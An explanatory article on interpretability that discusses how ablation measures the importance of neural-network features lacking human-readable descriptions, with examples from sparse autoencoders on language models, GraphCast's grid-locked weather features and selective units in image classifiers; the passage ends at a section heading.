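# Measuring what a neural network's features do when they have no human-readable description

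## Features, descriptions and the ablation test

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, into a prediction through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that chain over many examples until the predictions are good, so nobody plans the intermediate steps. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to find out what those steps compute. Researchers usually describe their findings in words, for example that one part of the network responds to dog faces and another to French text.

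Many parts of trained networks have no human-readable description so far. Researchers can still find out how much a part matters by disabling it, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. This procedure, called ablation, requires no knowledge of what the part represents. Importance and describability are therefore separate measurements, and a part of the network can score high on one and low on the other. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), a study of a network that forecasts time series, found that removing single internal variables did the most damage on average in a middle layer where only 25.8% of those variables had a label. In the final layer of the same component, 59.8% had a label, and removing single variables did less damage on average.

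### Activations and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out a new list. These lists are the network's activations. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a recursion in which a₀ is the input, each later layer computes aₗ = Fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last list is the output. Let h be the activation at the layer under study. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, h is a list of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a fragment of one). In GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, it is a list of 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe.

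A feature is one variable that the network computes inside h. It may be a single entry of the list, called a unit or a neuron, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the entries that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers differ on whether a feature must also make sense to people. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the word for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, which makes an undescribed feature a contradiction in terms. Joshi and colleagues define a feature by its geometry alone and treat its meaning as an open empirical question. Only the geometric definition lets researchers ask how much undescribed features contribute to what a network does.

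Directions became popular because single units often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Each dᵢ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, that stays the same for all inputs. Each fᵢ is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of feature i on this input. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that the sum does not reproduce. The formula omits a constant offset that also belongs in the sum. To compute the strengths, the SAE multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative results to zero and, in the common "TopK" design, keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to make e small.

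*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) gives typical sizes, with 4,096 features for GraphCast's 512 numbers. At any mesh point, 32 features are active and the rest have a strength of exactly zero. Forcing most strengths to zero is supposed to make each feature specific enough to understand, but the training procedure doesn't refer to human concepts.

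The decomposition is also not unique. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features on the language model Llama-3-8B. An SAE's features therefore depend on the training run as well as on the network.

### Three ways to lack a description

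A description is a statement in words, or a match to a known category, that lets a person predict when a feature is active or what it does. This definition is testable because predictions can be checked. Delisle and Tan gave one language model examples of text on which a feature was active and had it write an explanation. A second language model then used the explanation to distinguish new passages where the feature was active from passages where it was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average score for the 100 most important features in one SAE for the language model Pythia-1.4B was 0.551.

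That number is barely better than chance, but the average for the same features rose to 0.669 when the two language models swapped roles, so the describer accounted for some of the low score. A feature may lack a human-readable description only because the explainer was weak, the examples were too few, or the right specialist never saw them. Whether a description is readable also depends on the reader. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, which concerns input columns in data tables, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found that child-welfare workers had trouble with features already worded in plain English.

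Other researchers check features against a taxonomy, a fixed list of named concepts, and call a feature undescribed when it matches nothing on the list. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, a study of GraphCast, Gu and Last (2026) took eight standard physical variables and computed how far each one departed from its usual value at the places and times where a feature was active. A feature labeled "ascent" is active where air in the middle of the atmosphere is rising unusually fast. Gu and Last stress that the labels record a statistical association. The labels are also limited to concepts on the list. A feature that marked coastlines might match none of the eight variables, even though a person could easily identify it from a map.

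The third possibility is that no short description exists. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use a counting argument to argue that this possibility should be taken seriously. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can number all finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. If activations form an infinite set, there are more ways to split them into two groups than there are such numbers, so some splits have no finite description. On a real computer, the activation has only a finite number N of possible states, which can be split in 2ᴺ ways. Listing the states in one group would describe any split, but the list could be far too long to use.

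The counting is correct, but it covers every possible split, and Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of these are irrelevant to the network. Whether training ever produces a feature with no short description remains an empirical question. Every SAE feature already has an exact finite description, the formula that computes it from the input, but that formula includes all the weights of the earlier layers and is too long for a reader to use.

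Results from algorithmic information theory have the same limit. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some input, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the length of a complete and faithful explanation of a system whose output probabilities are exactly right. Both results concern perfect explanations of whole systems, so neither rules out a sentence that predicts one feature's activity most of the time. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates machine concepts that people could learn with effort from "alien concepts" that resist translation. It conjectures that few or no alien concepts are vital to a network's behaviour, a position it calls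 explanatory optimism.

Ablation cannot distinguish these situations because it uses only the network, the data, the feature's direction and strength, and a measure of error. If somebody finds a good description tomorrow, the feature's measured importance will not change. Pierucci and colleagues also separate locating a representation from interpreting it, and they accept that a feature with a clear causal effect may later turn out to have an ordinary human meaning. A large effect from an undescribed feature is a reason to search harder for a description, but it is not evidence that the search will fail.

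### The ablation effect

Write L for the average prediction error of the network on some set of test data. The ablation effect of a feature is

L(ablated) − L(original)

An ablation test runs the network twice on the same inputs, once unchanged and once with the feature's value replaced by an uninformative one. The feature's effect is the resulting increase in the error, L. For language models, L is usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the actual next token. Some researchers measure the error against the true answers and others against the original network's output. The effect can be negative when the error is measured against the true answers, because some features make predictions worse.

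For an SAE feature the simplest version subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and lets the later layers run on:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Subtracting the feature's term leaves the other terms of the sum and the error e unchanged, which matters because e may hold information that the network needs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use edits of this kind in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The alternative is to feed the later layers the SAE's reconstruction, without e, and to compare reconstructions with and without the feature, as Delisle and Tan do. That comparison measures how much the feature matters to a network already damaged by the loss of e. Another advantage of subtraction, which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out, is that an ablation has no strength setting to tune, whereas a researcher who amplifies a feature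 must choose by how much.

In general, the effect of an ablation cannot be determined from the activations alone, without running the edited network. Guo and colleagues prove that statistics of activations and outputs on natural inputs usually do not determine the result of an intervention, because the edit can push h in a direction in which natural inputs never vary. For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma-2-9B answers "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by an activation-based method hardly changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four language models, a regression on activations correctly predicted even the sign of the change in only 17–35% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect.

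A single averaged effect shows that a feature matters but not what it matters for. An effect profile breaks the effect down by class, position, token or output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2, using sentences where the next word should be one of two names already mentioned. Some SAE features are active mainly when one particular name is the right answer. On prompts where that name was correct, removing such a feature lowered the network's preference for it by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities). Removing the feature had almost no effect on other prompts. Even if the feature were identified only by a serial number, this profile would show that it supports the prediction of one name.

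The average can also hide a strong effect. Gu and Last found that ablating a GraphCast feature associated with vorticity, the local spin of the air, added little to the forecast error averaged over the globe, so a ranking by global error would have put it among the unimportant features. But the feature had a large effect near tropical cyclones. Holding it at its storm-free level around seven of them reduced the forecast fall in central pressure, which marks intensification, by a median of 3.0 hectopascals.

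A profile shows what depends on a feature downstream, but not what activates the feature, which most verbal descriptions are meant to explain. A researcher who divides the data finely enough will also find some subset with a large effect by chance, so the subsets need a second test on fresh data.

### What goes in the feature's place

Ablating a feature means replacing its value with some other value, and the choice of replacement changes the score. For example, let y = 2a + b, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A perfect model computes a and b internally and outputs 2a + b, so its error is zero. Suppose we now ablate a.

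Replacing a with zero makes the model output b. This is correct when a was 0 and off by 2 when a was 1, so the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for a mean of 2. Replacing a with its average value, ½, makes the model output 1 + b, which is always off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Replacing a with its value from another, randomly chosen example gives a mean squared error of 2 again, because the replacement is wrong half the time and the squared error is 4 when it is.

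| Value in place of a | Model's output | Squared error when a = 0 | Squared error when a = 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | b | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean (½) | 1 + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another example (a′) | 2a′ + b | 2 on average | 2 on average | 2 |
| Best constant (½) | 1 + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model, the data and the feature are the same in every row. The profile changes along with the total. Under zero replacement the feature seems to matter only when a is 1, while under mean replacement it matters equally in both cases. The ranking of features can also reverse. For example, a third variable c might equal 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and enter the sum with weight 3. Zero replacement gives c an effect of 8.91, more than four times that of a. Mean replacement gives it 0.09, less than a tenth of that of a. Because c is almost always 1, it carries little information,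 and its large score under zero replacement comes from setting it to a value it rarely takes.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about this input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. In the coin example, deletion accounts for an error of 1. The second unit of error under zero replacement is spoofing, because a zero in that position signals that a was 0.

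To fix this, they replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest average error. They find the constant by gradient descent, the stepwise search also used to train networks, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, even a random one, because its expected error is an average of the errors of the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any error above this minimum measured with a cruder method is therefore spoofing. In the coin example the best constant is the mean, as it always is for a linear model with squared error, but inside a deep network the two can differ a good deal.

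Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the network should complete with the other name. They ablated attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer-perceptron blocks, which process each token separately. For the median component, replacement with the optimal constant had 11.1% of the effect of zero replacement, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean replacement. By their argument, about nine tenths of the effect measured by zero ablation for a typical component was damage caused by inserting the zero.

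They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful and laborious method, which takes the replacement values from a near-identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampled values, and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is strong evidence against zero ablation of large components, though it comes from one sentence type in one small network. Optimal ablation also takes more work, since it needs a separate search for the constant for every component and task.

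*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is in general an arbitrary value for the network. The warning applies less strongly to sparse SAE features, because they are zero on most inputs anyway, so setting one to zero gives the later layers a value they often receive. This reason does not hold for a feature that is active on nearly every input, which behaves like c in the example. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask for a justified reference value instead of an automatic zero.

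The results of resampling also depend on which tokens are resampled. Delisle and Tan tried two rules on GPT-2. The first replaced the feature's value at every token with a random draw from its usual values, which can activate the feature where it had been inactive. The second replaced the value only where the feature was already active. Of the 50 features each rule ranked as most important, 4.0% had a counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start under the first rule, and 83.0% did under the second, so the two rules must have picked mostly different features.

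When the replacement value in an ablation changes, the pattern of effects across tasks can change less than the sizes of those effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the neurons tied to language tasks cut accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points when the replacement values came from an input with a different answer, and by 8.5 points when they were zero. The larger loss is unsurprising, since values from the wrong input push later layers toward a wrong answer. On tasks from another domain, the losses were 0.4 and 0.7 points respectively. Using zero more than halved the loss on language tasks, but with both replacements the loss was much larger on those tasks than on tasks from the other domain.

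The reverse experiment, in which researchers keep a few components and replace everything else, is more sensitive to the choice of replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the prediction survived in 33% of cases when researchers replaced the rest of the network with zeros and in 3% when they used resampled values. The ordinary ablation score for the same components changed by only seven points.

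### Matched controls

Moving a network's activations far enough in almost any direction will make its predictions worse. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of ablating a feature with the effect of ablating a matched control in the same way. The control is another feature or direction with similar activity or size.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without causal verification. The researchers trained three language models on synthetic clinical notes containing invented names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then looked for SAE features whose suppression would make the models forget these details. They tested three layers in each model and four kinds of detail, for a total of 36 cases. Their edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution, where an ablation subtracts it once, but the logic of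 the comparison is the same. By the usual measure, a drop in the probability of the private text, 17 of the 36 cases looked like successes.

As a control, Lee and colleagues pushed the activation equally far in a random direction at the same tokens. To pass, the chosen feature needed at least five times the control's effect on two different measures, and it also had to meet minimum effect sizes. One case passed: names at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The chosen feature there had about 2,000 times the control's effect, so the test is strict but possible to pass. Three cases passed when the required ratio was lowered to two. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the random push suppressed names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs.

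A random direction of equal size shows whether the direction of the edit matters or only its magnitude. But it may push the activation somewhere unnatural, so Gu and Last add a second control, SAE features that are active about as often as the target (to within 15%) but have no association with the storm. These show whether the target's content matters or whether any feature active as often would have the same effect. The vorticity feature removed 3.0 hectopascals, while the matched features removed a median of less than 0.1. The two kinds of control can lead to different conclusions. In one of the Llama cases of Lee and colleagues, the chosen feature had a larger effect than the random directions but a smaller one than 14 of 20 directions drawn from the same SAE.

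Some large effects come from the SAE itself, and these are especially likely to mislead anyone searching for important features that have no description. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values, so most of the variation in h lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that an SAE often builds this direction from several features that each point only partly along it and whose perpendicular parts cancel out. Removing one of these features leaves the others' perpendicular parts uncancelled. Removing only the perpendicular part of a top-ranked feature reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no counterpart in a second SAE.

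Pythia-1.4B's low description score rose when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the SAE's input and retrained the SAE. The average for the 100 most important features went from 0.551 to 0.732. Many of the features that had seemed both vital and impossible to describe were by-products of the decomposition. Researchers can check whether a described feature's effect fits its description, and a mismatch is a reason for suspicion. For undescribed features, they have to rely on controls and repeated training runs instead.

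### What an ablation establishes

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung holds associations, the middle rung holds the effects of interventions, and the top rung holds claims about what would have happened in a particular case under an intervention nobody made. Ablation belongs on the middle rung. It supports the claim that changing a feature in a specific way changes a specific measure of error on the data tested, but not that the feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour or that the effect will hold on other inputs.

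The coin example shows why an ablation result holds only for particular data. If a happens to be 0 throughout the test set, zero ablation finds no effect, although the model depends on a as much as before. The vorticity feature shows that the result also depends on the choice of metric. The restriction to a particular model matters in science too. If a forecast depends on some feature, that is a fact about how the network forecasts, and the atmosphere may work differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, insist that extending such a finding to the system being modelled requires independent evidence from the field in question.

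If ablating a feature has only a small effect, that is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant. Later layers can partly compensate for a missing feature, and several features may carry the same information, so that only removing them together does harm. In *From Correlation to Cause*, GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after losing fifteen name features at once, so those features contribute to the answer but are not required for it. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), destroying a behaviour by ablating a feature suggests that the feature was necessary on the tested inputs, and producing the behaviour by adding the feature suggests that it can be sufficient in that context.

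Even a large, well-controlled ablation effect doesn't show what a feature does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The song was disrupted because the sudden silencing disturbed regions downstream. To get from relevance to role, they advise stating what operation the feature might perform, then predicting where an ablation should do damage, how much, and which outputs it should not affect. Researchers can do this for a feature with no name, as long as they can write down the predictions before they run the test.

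## A weather model: features tied to the computing grid

GraphCast forecasts the weather by passing information around a fixed mesh of points that covers the globe. Some of its features follow storms or sea ice. Others are active at the same mesh points in all weather and match no physical variable. Gu and Last found that removing one of these fixed features raised a standard measure of global forecast error by 19%.

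### How GraphCast uses its mesh

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. For longer forecasts, the model uses its own predictions as inputs, so a two-day forecast takes eight steps. The inputs and outputs lie on a latitude-longitude grid of about a million points, with 227 weather values at each. Lam and colleagues trained the model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model.

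Between input and output, GraphCast works on a separate mesh. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four adds a new point in the middle of each edge, and six rounds of splitting give 40,962 points, called nodes. Each round keeps all the earlier nodes and the links between them. Three quarters of the nodes come from the last round and have only six links, all to close neighbours. Older nodes have links from several rounds, so a node from the first round has 36, the longest of which span thousands of kilometres. Lam and colleagues describe the older nodes as hubs for long-range communication.

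In each of 16 layers, the model computes a message along every link, adds up the messages arriving at each node, and uses the total to update that node's activation. All nodes share the same learned weights within a layer, so the results for a hub and an ordinary node can differ only if their activations or incoming messages differ.

Lam and colleagues trained a second version of the model without the long links, and its forecasts were worse for every variable, apart from some long-range forecasts high in the stratosphere. The drop in accuracy was especially large over the first five days for sea-level pressure and for geopotential, which measures the height of surfaces of equal pressure. Other weather models have adopted the design. FastNet uses the same kind of mesh, also with 40,962 nodes, according to *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction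 model* (2025).

### Features that stay in place

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on activations from GraphCast's eighth layer, using weather data from 1979 to 2019. One feature followed tropical cyclones. Two others tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette also found features whose average activity reproduced the pattern of GraphCast's mesh. They named these features grid-locked and described them as "spurious".

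They considered grid-locked features undesirable for interpretability because such features reflect the model's architecture rather than the physics in the data. They left open whether the features also harm the forecasts. An ideal model would treat the same weather the same way everywhere, so a strong imprint of the mesh might indicate a bias. But some nodes have long-range links and others don't, so one would expect their activations to differ somewhat.

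An earlier, smaller model had already shown traces of its mesh. In *Graph-based Neural Weather Prediction for Limited Area Modeling*, Oskarsson, Landelius and Lindsten (2023) adapted GraphCast's design to the Nordic region. The predicted weather maps had circular blemishes centred on nodes with more than eight neighbours. They hypothesised that these nodes' activations differ systematically from those of other nodes because they both hold information about local weather and relay information from far away. An SAE could pick up such a difference as a grid-locked feature. They did not test the hypothesis directly, but when they separated the long links from the bottom level of the mesh, the blemishes shrank and the forecasts generally improved.

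A feature tied to fixed places could also exist without being useful. When MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random, untrained weights, the SAE's most active features mainly marked particular regions of the globe. Finding a grid-locked feature is therefore not evidence that the forecast depends on it. Ablating the feature can provide that evidence, but MacMillan and Ouellette used their interventions to study the cyclone feature.

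### The rotation test

Gu and Last worked with the same SAE and began by making "grid-locked" a measurable property. They rotated the weather around the Earth's axis and left the mesh where it was. A rotation of 90 degrees, for example, can move a Caribbean storm to central Africa. A feature that responds to storms should move with the storm, while a grid-locked feature should remain active at its old nodes. For each feature f they computed a score:

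s_f = corr(rotated, stays) − corr(rotated, follows)

The first term is the correlation between the feature's activity on the rotated weather and its original activity at the same nodes. The second compares the activity on the rotated weather with the original activity pattern rotated by the same angle. The score is positive if the feature stays at the same mesh nodes and negative if it moves with the weather.

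Some patterns, such as a band around the equator, look the same after a rotation, so the two correlations don't show whether the feature stayed in place or followed the rotation. Gu and Last excluded a feature from the test at any angle where this happened. They used rotations of 45, 90, 135, 180 and 270 degrees and called a feature grid-locked if its score was at least 0.5 for all five. Six features met this criterion.

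The test shows that these features do not follow the weather, but not that they respond to the mesh's links. GraphCast also receives each node's latitude and longitude as fixed inputs, and a feature computed from these would stay in place under rotation, just as a feature computed from the node's number of links would. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by rotating the mesh while keeping the weather fixed. Features that depend on links should then move with the hubs, while features that depend on location should stay at the same latitude and longitude.

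### The effect of removing a grid-locked feature

Gu and Last set each of the six features to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast. They repeated this from six starting dates in 2020, about two months apart and all later than GraphCast's training data. For each grid-locked feature they also ablated a control in the same way. The control was an SAE feature that was not grid-locked but was active over a similar area and at nodes with similar connections. The comparison is

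d = RMSE(feature ablated) − RMSE(control ablated)

where RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared forecast error.

The main measure was the global error in z500, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. Maps of z500 show the large areas of high and low pressure that steer the weather, so forecasters often use z500 error as a headline score. Removing one grid-locked feature raised this error by an average of 1.50 metres over the six dates. That was 19% of the baseline error, which implies a baseline of about 7.9 metres. Removing a feature with similar coverage but a fixed pattern over land had almost no effect.

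A 19% increase is large in weather forecasting. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's z500 error was around 7–14% lower than that of the leading conventional system. On those figures, losing one of 4,096 features would more than cancel GraphCast's advantage on this variable.

The land feature is a useful control because it rules out the explanation that editing any fixed pattern of this size damages the forecast. However, Gu and Last matched the two features on area and connections but not on strength. If the grid-locked feature is much stronger at its nodes than the land feature is at its own, removing it is a bigger edit, which may explain part of the 1.50 metres. A push of equal size in a random direction would test this, but Gu and Last ran that control only for features associated with convection.

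### How features get physical labels

The grid-locked features have no physical label, and how much we can learn from this depends on how Gu and Last assigned labels. As the candidate label for a feature, they chose the physical variable that was furthest above or below its usual value where the feature was active. They averaged these differences over 24 separate stretches of ERA5 data.

Because weather patterns are large and smooth, a feature may line up with one by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Gu and Last shifted each feature's pattern of activity around the globe in 127 ways that kept its size, shape and latitude but broke its alignment with the weather. They kept a label only if the real alignment was stronger than chance, after correcting for testing many features at once. The best-matching variable also had to match better than the second-best by a wider margin than in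 95% of the shifted versions. Features that were about equally associated with several variables therefore got no label.

On artificial data with no real relation between features and weather, the procedure labelled 2.7% of features. At that rate, about 110 of 4,096 unrelated features would receive a label by chance. If few features received labels, these chance labels could make up more than 2.7% of all labels. The 2.7% rate and the labels used in the storm experiments both come from a shorter list of four variables: low-level vorticity, humidity, rising air and wind shear.

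The opposite mistake matters more for undescribed features. Because the procedure is strict, a feature might follow one of the variables and still fail to get a label. Gu and Last give no rate for this mistake, so a missing label alone is weak evidence that a feature has no physical meaning. The rotation test provides better evidence for the six grid-locked features. A feature that mostly stays in place when the weather moves cannot be closely following any weather variable, whether or not the variable is on the list.

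### Global and local importance

By contrast, the vorticity feature from the previous section has little effect on the global error but a large effect near storms. A feature associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, had similar effects in the storm experiments. Returning the convection feature to its storm-free level reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, far more than the matched controls did.

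A global average can easily miss effects of this size. Gu and Last made their storm edits within 1,500 kilometres of each storm's centre, an area that covers about 1.4% of the Earth's surface. Suppose that removing some feature added an independent error of 10 metres to z500 everywhere in that area and none elsewhere. The added error would exceed the typical error of the whole forecast, yet the global RMSE would rise from about 7.9 metres to 8.0:

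√(7.9² + 0.014 × 10²) ≈ 8.0

The increase is about 0.09 metres, roughly a seventeenth of the grid-locked feature's effect. Ranking features by global error would put the grid-locked feature far above one that ruined the forecast around a hurricane, but ranking them by their effect on the storm's depth could reverse the order.

Neither ranking is more correct in general. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise errors averaged over the whole globe, so a global score is closer to what training rewarded. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs the storm score. The choice of variable also matters. Gu and Last found that removing grid-locked features affected weather variables differently. GraphCast's geopotential forecasts depend heavily on the long links in the mesh, as the version trained without them showed, so damage to the mesh's communication should be easy to see in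 the z500 score.

The two sets of results also can't be compared directly, because the global test zeroed features over two days, while the storm test returned them to a normal level near one storm over four days. Ranking the features fairly would require applying the same edit to each one and reporting both scores.

### The largest of six effects

The 1.50-metre increase comes from one of six grid-locked features. Many of the others had smaller effects, especially those active over smaller areas. The largest of several measurements tends to overstate the true effect. If all six features had the same true effect and the measurements had independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the largest measurement would exceed the true effect by about 1.27σ on average. Testing several features also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of six independent tests has a 5%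 chance of finding an effect where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The main source of random error in this experiment is the choice of starting dates, because rerunning the network from the same date gives essentially the same forecast. The experiment uses only six dates. A simple remedy would be to use three of them to find the feature with the largest effect and the other three to measure that effect.

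The storm experiments suggest how much such a choice can matter. Gu and Last amplified the convection feature at five different strengths to see whether they could correct GraphCast's tendency to predict storms that are too weak. When they picked the best strength for each storm after seeing the results, the median reduction in error was 51%. When they chose each storm's strength using only the other six storms, the median error was 7.43 hectopascals, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.40. The vorticity feature still improved the forecast under the same check, with a median error of 2.54 hectopascals against 6.51 for the unmodified forecast.

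Selection among six features is unlikely to explain the whole 19% increase, since a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect, but it does limit the conclusion. Gu and Last argue that a feature can matter to the forecast without having a conventional physical meaning, and one sound example is enough to establish that. Showing that grid-locked features are important in general would require large effects from most of the six, which they did not find.

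The number six also depends on the SAE. Gu and Last used one SAE, and *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* shows how much the details can vary between SAEs. In five SAEs trained separately on the same layer of GraphCast, the feature that best matched the position of cyclones differed. Its match score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so some SAEs had one clear cyclone feature and others had several of similar quality.

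SAEs may divide the mesh's imprint in the same way. One SAE might capture most of it in a single feature with a large ablation effect, while another spreads it over several features with small effects. Removing all of an SAE's grid-locked features together, and repeating this with several SAEs, would measure the mesh's importance in a way that depends less on how any one SAE divides the imprint.

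### Zero as a replacement value

Zero is a questionable replacement for a grid-locked feature. The feature is active at the same nodes in all weather, so the later layers rarely receive a zero there. Gu and Last set it to zero at all eight steps of the forecast, and each step after the first also started from the previous step's damaged output. Some of the extra error may therefore come from the zero itself rather than from the loss of information.

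A better replacement for the grid-locked feature would be its typical level at the same place and time of year, as Gu and Last used in the storm experiments. If the error hardly rose with this replacement, the forecast would depend on the feature's steady presence at certain nodes but not on its day-to-day changes. If the error rose by a similar amount, those changes would have to carry information the forecast needs, even though the feature stays in the same place.

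### A description without physics

The description "active at these mesh nodes in all weather" lets a person predict when the grid-locked feature is active, probably better than the label "ascent" does, so the feature is not undescribed in the sense of the previous section. A taxonomy of physical variables would not include it, but an engineer who knows how the mesh works could easily add "position on the mesh" to the list.

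In GraphCast, then, a feature can be important without having physical meaning, which is what Gu and Last set out to test. This is weaker evidence that some important features cannot be described at all, but it does show how the choice of taxonomy can mislead. MacMillan and Ouellette called the grid-locked features spurious because they were looking for physics, and a search restricted to physical features would have missed a grid-locked feature whose removal increased the forecast error by more than a metre.

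### What the feature might do

Knowing where a feature is active doesn't explain what it does. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may carry the influence of local features, such as those for vorticity, to the forecast in distant regions. The role of hubs in the mesh makes this plausible. If a grid-locked feature does carry signals outwards from a storm, removing it should weaken the distant effects of amplifying the storm's vorticity feature.

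In a preliminary test, Gu and Last removed one grid-locked feature, number 2954, while amplifying the vorticity feature. The removal made a negligible difference to the changes that the amplification produced. This counts against a channel between those two features, but the test did not cover five other grid-locked features or the convection feature.

A feature with exactly the same strength in all weather could not carry information about a particular storm. To act as a channel, the feature would have to either vary in strength with the weather, which is consistent with a score of 0.5 on the rotation test, or change how a hub handles signals carried by other features.

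The second possibility suggests a simpler function, in which the grid-locked feature could mark which nodes are hubs. Hubs and ordinary nodes share the same weights, so the later layers can treat hubs differently only if something in the activations or the incoming messages distinguishes them. If the feature does this, setting it to zero would make the later layers process a hub as an ordinary node, and the errors would spread along the hub's long links. Replacing the feature with its usual level at each node should then do little harm, while swapping its values between hubs and ordinary nodes should do a lot, but nobody has reported either experiment.

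## Image classifiers: do the most selective units matter most?

An image classifier assigns each picture a class, such as "cat" or "bedroom", from a fixed list. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether the units in these networks that are easiest to interpret also matter most. This dispute was the first to treat importance and interpretability as separate properties. Earlier studies had described many units that respond to one kind of object, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues noted in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) that none had tested whether a network needs such units more than others.

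*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a post on DeepMind's website, reports that highly selective "cat neurons" are no more important than "confusing neurons", which respond to a seemingly random mixture of pictures. Other researchers confirmed the measurements but drew a different conclusion because they looked at the damage from deleting neurons one class at a time.

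### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues scored each unit by its class selectivity. They averaged the unit's activity over the test pictures of each class, took the highest of these averages, μ_max, and compared it with the average over all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 for a unit whose average activity is the same for every class, and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class.

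A unit can have a low selectivity score and still be easy to describe. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit with a strength of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would have a μ_max of 1 and a μ_rest of 5/9. Its selectivity would be only (1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9) ≈ 0.29, although the word "animal" describes it perfectly.

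A high score does not guarantee a good description either. ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000 classes. Suppose a unit is active on 10% of the pictures of Labradors and on 0.1% of the pictures in every other class, always at the same strength. Its selectivity is 0.98, but the label "Labrador" would be wrong for about nine in ten of the pictures that activate it, because the other 999 classes contain far more pictures in total. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found this problem in real networks. The most selective units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, missed many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or both.

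Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. They got similar results.

### Ablating selective units

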